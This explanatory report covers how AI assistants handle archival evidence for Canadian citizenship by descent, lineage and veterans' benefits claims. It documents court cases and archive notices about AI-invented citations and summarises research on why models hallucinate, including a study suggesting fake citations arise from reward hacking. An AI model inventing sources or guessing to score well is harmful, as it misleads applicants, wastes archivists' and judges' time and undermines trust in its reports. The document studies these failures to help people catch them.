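# How AI assistants should help people build official applications from archival records

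## What these applications must prove, and with what evidence

Many official applications depend on events that no living person saw. Someone who wants Canadian citizenship through a great-grandparent, a place in a hereditary society or compensation for an old service injury has to prove a birth, a parentage or a few months of military service. The proof is usually a record, meaning a document from the past such as a register entry, a census page or a service file. Archives, churches and government registries hold these records, and their collections have gaps. Applicants now ask general-purpose AI assistants, such as ChatGPT or Claude, to find the records, read them and write up the case. How serious an assistant's mistake is depends on what the authority (the agency, tribunal, court or society that decides the application) wants proved and what it accepts as proof.

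### Three kinds of claim

A lineage claim must prove descent from a particular person or people. The Daughters of the American Revolution, for example, admits women who can document descent from someone who aided American independence, and the society's genealogists check the papers. The stakes can be much higher than membership, as in Australian native title cases, where Indigenous groups assert rights to land under their traditional law. The Federal Court decides these cases, and the groups normally have to show, among other things, descent from the people who held the land when Britain claimed sovereignty. The society and the court each set their own rules of evidence.

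Citizenship by descent also runs through a family line, but a government officer decides it under a statute. In Canada, the officer works for Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), whose *Applications for citizenship certificates* requires the officer to confirm that the Canadian parent was born in Canada or naturalized before the applicant's birth, and that this person was the applicant's legal or biological parent. The officer also checks whether anyone may have lost Canadian citizenship or the older status of British subject. Until recently, the law mostly limited citizenship by descent to the first generation born abroad. Bill C-3, an amendment to the Citizenship Act, lifted that limit, and Immigration.ca's *Canadian Ancestry* now guides clients through a line that starts with a great-grandfather. Demand then rose, and Immigration News Canada's *New Canada Citizenship Proof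 Rules And Checklist June 2026* (2026) reports a queue of about 82,000 people on June 10, up from 56,000 in April.

Benefits claims usually depend on the applicant's own past. A US veteran who files a first disability claim with the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) has to show a current disability, something that happened during service, and a medical connection between them. In *Evidence needed for your disability claim*, VA asks for separation papers, service treatment records and medical evidence, and also allows "lay evidence", a written statement from the veteran or anyone else who knows the facts. A 1973 fire at the National Personnel Records Center in St. Louis destroyed some service records of veterans discharged from the Army and Air Force in certain periods. If a VA regional office denies the claim, the veteran can appeal to the Board of Veterans' Appeals, which looks at everything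 afresh, and then to a specialized court, whose review is more limited.

### An invented case

Take an American, Ellen Doyle, who wants a Canadian citizenship certificate. She and her family are invented. Her great-grandfather James was born near Chatham, New Brunswick, in the early 1880s, moved to Massachusetts as a young man and died there in 1951 without ever becoming a US citizen. His son Francis, Francis's son Robert and Robert's daughter Ellen were all born in Massachusetts. No birth record for James survives. Ellen has to prove four things:

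1. James was born in Canada.
2. James was the father of Francis.
3. Francis was the father of Robert.
4. Robert is the father of Ellen.

The last three are parent-child links, and each needs its own proof. Massachusetts birth certificates that name the parents should prove them. James's birth is harder to prove, which is a common problem in the region. CIC News' *Proof of Canadian citizenship* (2026), from a news site with ties to an immigration law firm, notes that Prince Edward Island had no civil registry before 1906 and that Nova Scotia recorded no births from 1877 to October 1908.

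### What one death certificate can prove

Suppose Ellen has James's death certificate. It gives his date of death as March 4, 1951, his age as 69, his birthplace as New Brunswick, and his parents' names. It names his son Francis as the informant, the person who supplied the family details. Genealogists split the question of whether the certificate is reliable into parts, and the New York Genealogical and Biographical Society lists sources, information and evidence as separate things to analyze.

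The source is the document itself, and it is either original or derivative. The certificate in the Massachusetts files is an original, while a website index entry that someone typed from it is derivative. Each round of copying can introduce errors, such as Dayle for Doyle or 64 for 69.

Information is what the source contains, item by item, and what matters is who knew it. The doctor who certified the death had first-hand information about its date. Francis had only second-hand information about the birthplace, since he was born decades after the event and was repeating what his family had told him. So one sheet of paper, original throughout, holds a strong statement about a death and a much weaker one about a birth. (Genealogists often call these "primary" and "secondary" information. Canada's immigration department uses the same two words for something else, and an assistant that mixes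 up the two senses will give bad advice.)

Whether evidence is direct or indirect depends on the researcher's question. The entry "New Brunswick" is direct evidence of where James was born because it states the place. The certificate is only indirect evidence of when he was born, because the reader must calculate that a man aged 69 on March 4, 1951 was born between March 1881 and March 1882. Negative evidence is the absence of something that should be present, and here it has to come from a second record. If the Canadian census of April 1881 lists James's parents and two older children but not James, he was probably born after the census taker visited. An empty search result is not negative evidence of this kind, because the index may have his name wrong.

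The certificate also bears on the second fact, since it names Francis as James's son. This is direct evidence for a link. The person who gave it had an obvious interest in the family, but in 1951 he had no interest in a citizenship claim that his granddaughter would make some seventy-five years later.

### The Genealogical Proof Standard

Sorting evidence does not settle when there is enough of it. For that, American genealogists use the Genealogical Proof Standard, which the Board for Certification of Genealogists, a credentialing body, maintains. It has five elements, and a conclusion has to meet all of them:

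1. The researcher has done reasonably exhaustive research.
2. Each source has a complete and accurate citation, the details that let someone else find it.
3. The researcher has analyzed the evidence thoroughly and compared the pieces with one another.
4. The researcher has resolved any conflicts in the evidence.
5. The researcher has written a sound conclusion that rests on the strongest evidence.

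For James, the first element means looking well beyond the death certificate, to parish registers, the 1891 census, his marriage record and his siblings' records. The fourth would apply if, say, a US census made him two years older than the certificate does. Ellen would then have to explain why one record deserves more trust, rather than just pick the date she liked. According to Evidence Explained's *The Academic's QuickGuide to Family History* (2014), an assertion about kinship or identity has no credibility if it does not meet all five elements.

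Selberg (2010) recounts in *Evidence Standards in Genealogical Research* that genealogists once borrowed the legal phrase "preponderance of the evidence", the usual American name for "more likely than not". In practice, they applied a test closer to "clear and convincing" evidence, which is stricter, and the mismatch confused people for years. The Board dropped the phrase in 1997 and published the present standard in 2000. By its own terms, the standard does not require proof beyond the shadow of a doubt. The objection that "something else could have happened" is not enough on its own to defeat a conclusion that meets the standard, but new evidence can reopen any conclusion.

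### How sure the authority has to be

Canadian officers decide on the balance of probabilities. IRCC's *Decision making*, the department's instructions to its staff, defines this as a probability of more than 50%. The instructions rank this standard above "mere possibility or suspicion" and "reasonable grounds to believe", and below proof beyond a reasonable doubt. The burden of proof lies with the applicant, as IRCC's *Citizenship* (2017) also states, so the applicant loses if the probabilities are equal.

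This standard favors applicants in some ways, since officers initially presume that what applicants submit is true and are instructed not to be overly suspicious. But they must give no weight to speculation, which language models easily produce and which IRCC defines as an assertion that may sound plausible but is a mere guess.

Officers weigh a document by asking, among other things, whether it is the best one available, whether the issuer had the authority to issue it and no stake in the outcome, whether anyone can verify it, and how close in time it is to the event. James's death certificate does well on most of these questions but badly on the last, because it was issued about seventy years after his birth.

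The staff instructions have officers apply the standard to each requirement in turn, but *IRCC groups your citizenship by descent documents into primary and secondary tiers*, a CIC News article (Moosapeta, 2026), describes the test as whether the claim as a whole is more likely true than not. The two tests can give different results for long family lines. If four facts are independent and each is 60% likely, every fact passes on its own, but the chance that all four are true is only about 13% (0.6⁴). For the whole line to pass 50%, each fact would need to be about 84% likely. The difference is small for Ellen because almost all the doubt in her case is about the Canadian birth. With that birth at 60% and the other three links at 98%, the whole line is still about 56% likely. A family with weak records in several generations could pass the first test and fail the second, and IRCC's instructions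 do not work through such a case.

Unlike Ellen, a veteran wins when the evidence is evenly balanced. Under the U.S. Code's *Claimant responsibility; benefit of the doubt*, the claimant still has to present and support the claim, but VA must decide a material issue for the claimant when there is "an approximate balance of positive and negative evidence" on it.

eCFR's *Reasonable doubt*, the regulation that carries out the rule, limits it to doubt "within the range of probability as distinguished from pure speculation or remote possibility". VA cannot use the rule to reconcile an actual contradiction in the evidence. It applies where official records are missing, particularly when the veteran describes an incident in combat or similar conditions and the account fits the known hardships. It can therefore help veterans whose files burned in St. Louis, but they still need some positive evidence.

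"Approximate balance" depends on how persuasive the evidence is, not on how many opinions favor each side, as the facts of the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bufkin v. Collins* (2025) show. Joshua Bufkin, who had served briefly in the Air Force, claimed post-traumatic stress disorder. One physician diagnosed it, two found that he did not meet the criteria, and a fourth thought he had it but allowed that other doctors might disagree. Counting the fourth opinion in his favor, the split was two to two, and Bufkin argued that the evidence was roughly equal. The Board of Veterans' Appeals disagreed because it found one of the negative reports especially persuasive and noted that the physician who made the diagnosis had not seen Bufkin's military or medical records. The Supreme Court then held, by seven votes to two, that the specialized veterans' court may overturn such a weighing only for clear error.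 An assistant that tells a veteran "ties go to you" therefore leaves out most of what matters, which is how much weight the first people who read the file give each document.

The genealogical standard concerns whether the research was good enough to support the conclusion, while the legal standards concern how probable the conclusion is given the documents in the file. An officer could properly accept a birthplace that is 55% likely to be correct, even if a certified genealogist would call the evidence unfinished. Conversely, an applicant can reason flawlessly from website printouts and still fail because the documents came from the wrong source. This became more likely in Canada in June 2026.

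### What Canada accepts for each generation

On June 17, 2026, days after recalling some certificates, IRCC revised its document checklist. In *Canada just changed what counts as proof of citizenship by descent*, Moosapeta (2026) calls a one-word change the most consequential. Documents must now come from the "original" authority rather than the "appropriate" one. The day before the revision, Moving2Canada reported, Immigration Minister Lena Diab answered an opposition critic's question by saying, "Genealogy websites are not enough."

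IRCC's *Apply for a Canadian citizenship certificate* calls for "authentic, reliable and verifiable documents for every generation". Third-party records cannot support an application on their own. IRCC tells people who find such records that official documents probably exist and that they should request them from the original authority, which is the body that "created or keeps the record". An archive that has taken over an old parish register therefore qualifies as an original authority.

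The applicant sends at least one document for each person in the line, chosen from a list that begins with the provincial or territorial birth certificate. An applicant who lacks someone's birth certificate may send substitutes, again from the original authority. In the summer of 2026, IRCC gave the Association of Canadian Archivists a slide presentation that sorts the documents into primary and secondary tiers. The applicant must provide at least one primary document for each ancestor and may add secondary documents, which the officer will consider.

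| Document | On canada.ca | Tier in the slides |
|---|---|---|
| Provincial or territorial birth certificate | Listed | Primary |
| Foreign birth certificate showing parent and child | Listed | Primary |
| Canadian citizenship, naturalization or retention certificate, or certificate of registration of birth abroad | Listed | Primary |
| British naturalization certificate issued in Canada; proof of British subject or landed immigrant status before 1947 (1949 for Newfoundland and Labrador) | Listed | Primary |
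| Hospital record of birth; record from a physician or midwife who witnessed it | Listed, if a birth certificate is missing | Secondary |
| Baptismal record, if the baptism took place within a reasonable time after birth | Listed, if a birth certificate is missing | Secondary |
| Census record; boat manifest | Listed, if a birth certificate is missing | Secondary |
| Marriage, death, military and immigration records; passports; entries in the Canada Gazette, the government's official journal | Not listed | Secondary |

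"Secondary" here refers to how much weight a document carries, so a secondary document can still be an original source full of first-hand information. Moosapeta gives the example of a baptismal record from the Quebec diocese that keeps the register. This record is secondary but comes from the original authority, whereas a screenshot of the same entry from a subscription site is a third-party record.

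It is unclear how much secondary evidence makes up for a missing birth certificate. Moosapeta warns that IRCC can find a generation unproven if it rests on secondary evidence alone, and that IRCC has published no formula. Yet the official page clearly allows for missing birth certificates, and its list of substitutes is open-ended. Moosapeta (2026), in *Your family records aren't certified*, also reports that the slides include an instruction for officers to assess all relevant evidence. Most likely, secondary documents can prove a generation when the applicant shows that nothing better exists. IRCC asks anyone who can't supply official documents to explain why in writing and to prove that they tried to get them.

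The public knows about the tiers mainly second-hand. IRCC presented them to archivists, the association released the slides to its members with a caution that the information could change, and a law firm's news site wrote them up. An assistant can use the tiers to judge which documents to look for first, but when it tells a user what the rule is, it should rely on canada.ca and check the page that day. Summaries go out of date quickly. In June, both Immigration News Canada and Moving2Canada described the acceptable baptismal documents as "certified". By October, the official page listed "copies or certified records" as acceptable, so an assistant working from the June articles could lead someone to pay for a certification they don't need.

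Official pages also go out of date. IRCC's *Guide for Paper Applications for a Citizenship Certificate for Adults and Minors* still warns people whose Canadian parent was also born abroad that the first-generation limit may exclude them. An assistant that found only that passage might tell Ellen not to apply. Another rule in the guide appears to be current, but applicants could easily miss it. IRCC does not accept Quebec birth or marriage certificates issued before 1994, even though an official body issued them.

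Ellen's three links look sound. She can order long-form birth certificates for Francis, Robert and herself from Massachusetts, and all three count as primary. She should also order James's marriage certificate. An older staff list, IRCC's *Documents establishing citizenship*, calls for the parents' marriage certificate "if applicable" when someone was born abroad before 1947, because a person could then claim through the father only if the parents were married.

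For James's own birth, Ellen has the death certificate, which is secondary evidence in IRCC's sense and gives only second-hand information about the birth. The 1891 census would place him in New Brunswick at about nine years old, if she can get the page from the archive that keeps it. She does not know whether a baptismal entry from 1881 or 1882 exists, but it would be far better than either, since a priest would have written it within weeks or months of the birth, probably with the parents present.

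## Documented cases of invented sources in claims and filings

If Ellen asks an assistant where James was baptized, it may cite a parish, volume and page for an entry that does not exist. Such an entry is an invented source, meaning a cited record, report or court case that does not exist. A misreported source exists but concerns someone else or does not support the claim. Archivists now regularly get requests for invented sources, and courts around the world have issued more than two thousand decisions about false material that AI produced or probably produced.

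### What archivists receive

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) runs some of the world's most used research archives. In December 2025, its archivists warned in an *Important notice* that chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot may invent catalogue numbers, document descriptions and even whole platforms. Vergano's *AI Slop Is Spurring Record Requests for Imaginary Journals* gives two examples, the Journal of International Relief and the International Humanitarian Digital Repository. The ICRC adds that when nobody can find a reference, the citation may be incomplete or another institution may hold the document, and that a failed search does not mean the archive is withholding something. The notice goes too far in claiming that these tools always produce an answer and cannot indicate that no information exists. Assistants do sometimes say that they found nothing, though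 not reliably.

The best-known estimate comes from the Library of Virginia, the state's archive and research library. Sarah Falls, who runs its researcher services, told Vergano that the library estimates ChatGPT now generates 15% of its emailed reference questions. Only some of those emails contain invented citations, and the library gave no figure for how many. In a 2026 blog post, the library describes a growing number of AI-written queries, often citing nonexistent historical documents that it supposedly holds.

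These requests take a lot of time because, as Falls put it, "it is much harder to prove that a unique record doesn't exist." A published book appears in many catalogues, whereas a letter or register page may exist in one copy in one box. Emilia Marcyk, a reference librarian at Michigan State University, told WCMU (2026) that she can't definitively prove a reference is false, only say where she would expect to find it and that it isn't there. The Library of Virginia plans to ask researchers to vet their sources and disclose which ones came from AI, and expects to limit the time staff spend on verification. As a result, people with a real but obscure reference will probably get less help.

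Chatbots also send people to collections they would otherwise have missed. McQuirter (2026), in *AI for Archival Research?*, reports this from the reference desk of the Hagley Library in Delaware, along with the usual requests for nonexistent items. He also mentions requests for new material that the staff have not yet processed, so a failed request does not always mean that the assistant made something up.

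The example closest to Ellen's situation comes from *Limitations of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Genealogical Research*, by American Ancestors, a genealogical society in Boston. In the summer of 2025, someone asked ChatGPT for the marriage record of two people in Boston in the late 1700s. ChatGPT gave a date and three places to find the record: the website FamilySearch, the society's own website and the Massachusetts State Archives. The person then asked the society's staff to locate it. They searched both websites for the names and checked the exact pages ChatGPT had given in the city record books, but found no such marriage.

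All three were sensible places to look, which made the answer convincing. The staff could show that the cited pages held no such entry, but the couple may still have married, in Boston or elsewhere. American Ancestors mentions no application that depended on the record and describes no harm beyond the staff's lost time.

### Murray v Victoria

In Australia, false references reached a court in a native title claim that depended on descent. The Wamba Wemba people's claim began in 2022, and their lawyers, Massar Briggs Law, relied on anthropological and historical reports. In January 2025, the firm filed a summary of who belonged to the claim group and how the group made decisions, with numerous footnotes to these reports. The Federal Court of Australia's *Murray on behalf of the Wamba Wemba Native Title Claim Group* (2025) explains what was wrong with the footnotes and how the errors arose.

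Another organization in the case, First Nations Legal & Research Services, had to produce the documents cited in the footnotes. Its staff spent substantial time searching their own database and then public ones. They called the citations "fabricated" and concluded that most of the documents did not exist and that the firm had cited the others incorrectly.

An inexperienced junior solicitor wrote the footnotes. In late 2024, she was preparing an amended version of the claim away from the office, without the firm's copies of the reports. She looked for each citation in Google Scholar, considered the results and used the first one, believing it was correct. Later she copied many of these footnotes into the summary and made new ones in the same way. When First Nations Legal & Research Services raised the possibility that AI had been used, she tried to repeat her searches and got different results,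 which she could not explain. The firm's principal solicitor did not know of anyone who had checked her work.

The judge in *Murray*, which people often cite as a case about AI, only inferred that AI was involved. He wrote that it "seems likely" the citations came from generative AI, "possibly associated with Google Scholar". Nobody had identified a tool or kept the original search results. The summary at the top of the judgment and the costs order both present the use of AI as a fact, so someone who reads only those parts will be more certain than the judge was.

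The firm itself had to pay the costs its false citations had caused the other parties, on an indemnity basis, which covers more of their actual spending than an ordinary costs order. The judge did not refer anyone to the legal regulator, because the solicitor was inexperienced, the firm had acted as soon as it heard of the problem, and both solicitors had apologized or expressed regret. He gave the claimants permission to correct the footnotes, and the claim continued. He published his reasons only in July 2025, after colleagues told him that false citations were a growing problem.

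The judge faulted the junior solicitor for not checking her citations against the copies in the firm's office, so some of the false footnotes probably replaced citations to genuine reports that the firm already had. Those footnotes made real evidence impossible to find, whereas the Boston citation apparently had no record behind it. The errors were discovered because another organization had to obtain every document in the footnotes, a check that few paper applications get.

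### Immigration appeals in the United Kingdom

In immigration cases, the invented sources are mostly court decisions. A barrister used ChatGPT to draft the grounds of appeal in the Upper Tribunal's *MS (Professional Conduct; AI Generated Documents) Bangladesh* (2025). The grounds cited a nonexistent 2010 Court of Appeal decision, "Y (China)", to support the argument that an earlier decision had given too much weight to delay. The reference number belongs to *YH (Iraq)*, which is not about delay. A judge in the lower tribunal gave permission to appeal, partly on the delay argument, and the Upper Tribunal later found that the invented case had contributed to that decision.

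The problem came to light in June 2025, when an Upper Tribunal judge asked the barrister to turn to the relevant paragraph of *Y (China)*. The barrister suggested two other cases instead, one of them a European judgment from 2001, although the argument concerned a British statute from 2004. The judges gave him a copy of a recent High Court ruling on false citations and time over lunch to consider his position. During the break he asked ChatGPT about *Y (China)* again. He then told the tribunal that the case was genuine, named three judges who he said had decided it, and later handed in nine pages of printout. Four days later he wrote that he had meant *YH (Iraq)*, and he did not admit the truth until July.

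The tribunal referred the barrister to his regulator, the Bar Standards Board. It did not involve the police, because it accepted he had not known that ChatGPT could produce false cases. But it found that he had tried to mislead the judges and that his letter about *YH (Iraq)* was dishonest.

His lunchtime check failed because he put the question to the tool that had given him the case. Three judges of the same tribunal, the Upper Tribunal, tried something similar in *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026), where "UK" stands for an anonymous appellant. An immigration adviser had cited a case called "Horleston" in an asylum appeal, with a reference number that belongs to an equal pay dispute. The judges asked Google's AI about "Horleston", and it described the case and named the judges it said had decided it. When they reworded the question, the names changed. All the judges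 it named could plausibly have been sitting in the Court of Appeal at the time.

The adviser at first "unequivocally" denied using a tool like ChatGPT for the grounds. After going through his browsing history and finding no explanation, he guessed that he had clicked on "AI Mode" in a Google search without realizing it. As in *Murray*, someone may have used generative AI while believing it was an ordinary search engine, so asking people whether they used AI won't catch every case. The tribunal said it would have reported the adviser if he had not already reported himself to two regulators. He also admitted pasting client emails and Home Office decision letters into ChatGPT, which the tribunal treated as a breach of confidentiality.

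The same decision deals with a student from Pakistan, Fiza Munir, whom the Home Office had refused permission to stay after her studies. Her solicitors' application for judicial review cited four cases wrongly. One was a real decision by the judge reading the papers, but the application placed it in the wrong court and attributed a ruling to it that he had not made. The judge could not find another, "OE (Nigeria)", and the firm later said it had meant a case with a different name, year and number.

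The solicitor responsible blamed a part-time trainee, who turned out to be his brother, and said the trainee had relied on an old template, blogs and personal notes. He told the judges that his staff had no access to AI, and they pointed out that anyone with Google has it. He eventually accepted that AI had generated the false citations, and the tribunal referred him to the solicitors' regulator. The judges wrote that he had a duty to check for errors, whether they came from a trainee or ChatGPT.

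The Upper Tribunal has since changed its judicial review form to require legal representatives to confirm that every case they cite exists, can be found from the citation, and supports the point they cite it for. "Horleston" would fail the first requirement because there is no such case, and the judge's own decision in the Munir case, though real, would fail the other two.

### Immigration appeals in the United States

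Two US federal appeals courts punished immigration lawyers within three days of each other in June 2026. In the Ninth Circuit's *LNU v. Blanche* (2026), lawyers for a family seeking asylum filed an opening brief that cited two cases that do not exist, "Eduardo v. Garland" and "Lay v. Holder", and attributed quotations to two real cases that do not contain them. The government's lawyers did not point out the invented cases in their reply. One of the family's own lawyers found them while preparing for the hearing.

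The lawyers then told the court that their citations to the two cases were typographical errors and offered real cases with similar names, *Udo v. Garland* and *Lai v. Holder*, which did not support the arguments. At the hearing, one of them denied three times that anyone had used AI before conceding that it was possible. An unlicensed law graduate had written the brief, and no licensed lawyer had read the cases it cited. The court also found "Eduardo" cited in a brief the firm had filed for another client.

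Each lawyer had to pay $2,500 and was suspended from practicing before the court for six months. The judges attributed the suspension to the lawyers' repeated lack of candor and said that an immediate, open correction might have led to a lighter penalty. They did not punish the use of AI as such. The family was not harmed, since the court had already granted their petition in November 2025.

The brief in the Seventh Circuit case *Perez-Castillo v. Blanche* (2026) included false statements about the client's own life. Heriberto Perez-Castillo wanted to avoid removal to Mexico and had to show, among other things, that his removal would cause his wife exceptional hardship. His brief contained 24 false or untraceable quotations and at least seven cases that did not exist or carried the wrong court's name. It also referred to "credited testimony" that his children were "deeply integrated into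 local schools", when all of them were over 25 and had left school. It mentioned extensive documentation of political insecurity in Mexico, but the file contained no evidence of that.

The lawyer who signed the brief had paid another lawyer to write it and had not reviewed it. The writer said she had used ChatGPT only to check grammar and style, and that it had inserted facts and altered correct citations without being told to. The judges doubted that a grammar check would produce such pervasive errors. They fined the signer $5,000, admonished the writer and referred the matter to the disciplinary body for Illinois lawyers. If the writer's account is true, people who ask an assistant to polish a family history should compare the result with their own draft line by line.

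The writer understood that she was to fix the case citations, so the second version of the brief cited real cases but kept the false statements about the family and at least two of the false quotations. The signer filed it the night before the hearing, again without reviewing it. Perez-Castillo lost, but his claim would have failed anyway because an earlier lawyer had given up the hardship argument on appeal and a criminal conviction barred the relief he wanted.

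### Benefits claims

A Social Security claimant lost her lawyer over a brief that the lawyer had hired someone else to write. In July 2025, the judge in *Mavy v. Commissioner of Social Security Administration*, a case in the US District Court for the District of Arizona, ordered the lawyer to explain citation errors that appeared to be AI-generated. Most of the cases cited in the brief were invented, misleading or unsupported. According to Ropes & Gray, a law firm that tracks such orders, the lawyer's office had warned the contract writer that courts were cracking down on AI, and the writer had acknowledged the warning.

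Martinson (2025) reported in *Judge Removes Atty From Case Over 'Egregious' Citations* that the judge removed the lawyer from the case and ended her permission to practice in Arizona. PPC Land's *Arizona court sanctions lawyer for AI-generated false citations* adds that she had to write to three judges whose names appeared on the invented cases. The claimant had 45 days to find a new lawyer or continue without one.

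Law360's *Noting AI Fabrications, Other Issues, Judge Sanctions Pro Se Disability Claimant* (2025) reports that a federal judge in Ohio dismissed the case of a man who was representing himself in a dispute over long-term disability benefits. The dismissal was without prejudice, which normally leaves a person free to file again. The judge also imposed a $1,500 penalty and restricted his future filings. The reasons included his repeated failure to appear as well as citations that AI had made up, so it is hard to say what sanctions the citations alone would have brought.

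Claimants can also find false quotations in the other side's papers, whatever their origin. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), a dispute over drug coverage under the military health program, the claimant told the court that a government lawyer had filed fabricated quotations and misstated what earlier cases had decided. The court checked and found he was right.

### How many cases there are

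Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, maintains the most widely cited count of such cases. On November 23, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reported that Charlotin's database contained 2,334 cases. Eleven months earlier, Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) had reported 712.

The quarterly numbers have been falling. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. The fourth quarter had 117 by late November, on pace for about 200 by the end of the year. He attributes most of the decline to better AI models and tools, and he does not think the total is large, all things considered.

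Some of the decline may disappear as more decisions come to light. The four quarters add up to 1,390 cases, but the database grew by 1,622 between the two reports. Most of the other 230 or so are presumably older decisions that Charlotin found or received late. If recent decisions also take months to reach him, the counts for the latest quarters are too low. Still, the decline has lasted all year, and better models are a plausible reason for it. Many of the filings in this section date from 2024 and 2025, so they are weak evidence of how often the assistants of late 2026 invent sources.

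Most of the decisions in the database involve people who represent themselves, according to Hicks (2026), *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*. The legal data company Vaquill counted 1,492 American entries in October 2026 and found that 885 were for self-represented people and 587 involved lawyers. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), written by a British barrister, classifies 64 of its 100 entries as self-represented and 18 as lawyers. Lawyers probably figure so prominently in published accounts, including the cases above, because judges write at length about a professional's conduct. Judges can be gentler with other people. In *Perez-Castillo*, the Seventh Circuit recalled that it had recently declined to sanction a self-represented person over a few nonexistent quotations.

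Neither collection can show which group makes more mistakes, as Lee points out about his own, because nobody knows how many filings each group prepares with AI. Lee's collection also includes suspected and disputed cases. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* mostly contains decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-generated falsehoods, but some entries are exceptions in which the use of AI remained unconfirmed. His database is also of little use for comparing assistants, because by Vaquill's count only 117 of its 587 American entries involving lawyers name a tool. About half of those name ChatGPT, which is also the most widely used assistant.

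### The missing evidence on paper applications

None of these cases or notices documents an invented birth, marriage, census or service record in a paper application to a citizenship office, a lineage society or a benefits agency. *Murray* involved a real claim, but it was before a court, and the false footnotes cited modern reports about the past.

Invented sources may also appear in applications for citizenship or benefits without being documented. Court decisions are often public, and a judge can look up a cited case in minutes, but these applications are private. An officer who cannot verify a baptism may refuse the application for lack of proof, without publishing reasons and perhaps without suspecting AI. The applicant may not realize that AI invented the record either. Collections like Charlotin's would miss such a refusal unless it led to a court decision that discussed AI.

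Canada's original-authority rule probably stops some invented records before anyone files them, because an archive can't copy a page it doesn't have. If an assistant invents a baptism for James, Ellen will most likely find out when the archive replies, after losing time and perhaps a search fee. The risk is greater in the parts of an application that she writes herself, such as a family history or the letter explaining why a birth certificate is missing. An invented detail could remain there, much as the false statements about the Perez-Castillo children remained after the brief was corrected.

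Misreported records are harder to catch than invented ones. The Ninth Circuit described a similar problem with case law in *LNU*, warning that errors about real cases are more likely to go unnoticed than invented cases because someone has to read the source closely to spot them. Suppose an assistant finds a real 1881 baptism record for a different James Doyle, in a parish twenty miles away. The archive can issue a genuine copy, and Ellen can submit it believing it is her great-grandfather's.

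## Why assistants invent or misread sources, and how often

An assistant that gives Ellen the wrong James Doyle has merged two people who share a name. It can also invent the baptism or misreport a source, for example by citing a real census page for a birth date that the page does not give. Even with the right register page, it can misread the priest's handwriting, so that "Doyel" becomes "Doyle" or 1881 becomes 1884. These failures have different causes, so a remedy for one may not fix the others. Web search, for instance, makes some inventions less likely but does not distinguish one James Doyle from another.

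### How a model comes to invent a record

Every assistant runs on a language model, a program that developers first train to reproduce the patterns in an enormous collection of text. That text contains a great many archival citations that give a parish, a volume, a range of years and a page, so the model learns to write citations with all the right parts in the right order. But the model can't work out from this pattern whether a particular baptism is on page 112 or page 211. It can only learn that from text that mentions the entry, and if nobody has ever typed up the register, there is no such text.

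*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gave this argument a mathematical form. It compared writing a true statement with judging whether a given statement is true. Writing is at least as hard, and under certain conditions a model's rate of false statements is at least about twice its rate of mistakes on the true-or-false task. One condition is that wrong answers far outnumber right ones. A birthday has 364 wrong dates for each right one, and if James's baptism could be on any page of 20 volumes of 300 pages each, there are 5,999 wrong pages to cite. A model that cannot tell which page is right will usually cite a wrong one if it answers.

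To estimate how often this happens, Kalai and colleagues used an idea from Alan Turing. If many items in a sample appear only once, the sample is probably missing many others. So if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong after this first stage of training, even when the text contains no errors. Baptisms of ordinary people in the 1880s must be a much worse case, since most of them appear online either never or only once, on somebody's family tree.

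The argument doesn't make invention inevitable, since, as the paper points out, a program could answer a fixed list of questions correctly and reply "I don't know" to everything else. Developers also train their models further after the first stage, partly to reduce false statements. Yet when Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

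### Why guessing pays

Their explanation is that the usual tests reward guessing. Most give a model one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for saying it doesn't know. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of guessing James's parish correctly. Over a hundred such questions, a model that always guesses earns about five points and produces about 95 false records. A model that always says it doesn't know produces no false records but scores zero, so it looks worse on the test.

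Kalai and colleagues propose to tell the model, in the test itself, to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, and to deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. If *p* is the chance that the answer is right, a guess is worth *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) on average. This is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. (The paper prints the penalty for a 75% threshold as 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

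| Chance that the answer is right | No penalty | Penalty 1 (*t* = 50%) | Penalty 3 (*t* = 75%) | Penalty 9 (*t* = 90%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | +0.05 | −0.90 | −2.80 | −8.50 |
| 60% | +0.60 | +0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | +0.80 | +0.60 | +0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | +0.95 | +0.90 | +0.80 | +0.50 |

An abstention scores zero in every column, so without a penalty even the 5% guess scores higher. If Ellen relies on a false citation, she pays a search fee and perhaps waits months, while "I don't know" does her almost no harm. The columns on the right are therefore closer to her interests.

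The paper examined ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining and one gave partial credit. This scoring clearly favors guessing, but it is less clear how much it explains assistants' false statements. Developers use these tests to compare finished models, which is not the same as training on them, and the paper cites research in which later training reduced false statements.

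A related explanation is that developers train models toward answers that human or automated raters prefer. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) argues that this rewards answers that look well supported, and that an invented citation looks as good as a real one to a rater who does not check it. The study is designed to measure invention at successive training stages of the same models, which should show whether the later stages make it worse. That is a better test than comparing one company's model with another's.

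### How often models invent references without search

The most useful recent figures come from medicine. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed one reference from each of 69 passages from published papers and asked the models to supply it without web search. They collected 24,518 usable responses and searched four indexes for every title.

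In 55% of the responses, the model named a paper that does not appear in any of the indexes. Only 15% were correct in every detail checked. The five models released in 2026 did better, inventing a paper in 35% of responses and giving fully correct answers in 32%. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate of fully correct responses, at 55%, and GPT-5.5 had a rate of 48%.

Many of the other responses named a real paper but got the details wrong. When the title and identifier were right, the journal and year nearly always were too, but the author list was correct only about half the time. Typically the model gave the right first author and made up the rest. The equivalent in a record citation would be the right parish and year with an invented page number or invented godparents. These errors are easy to miss because someone who checks the first few details will find them correct.

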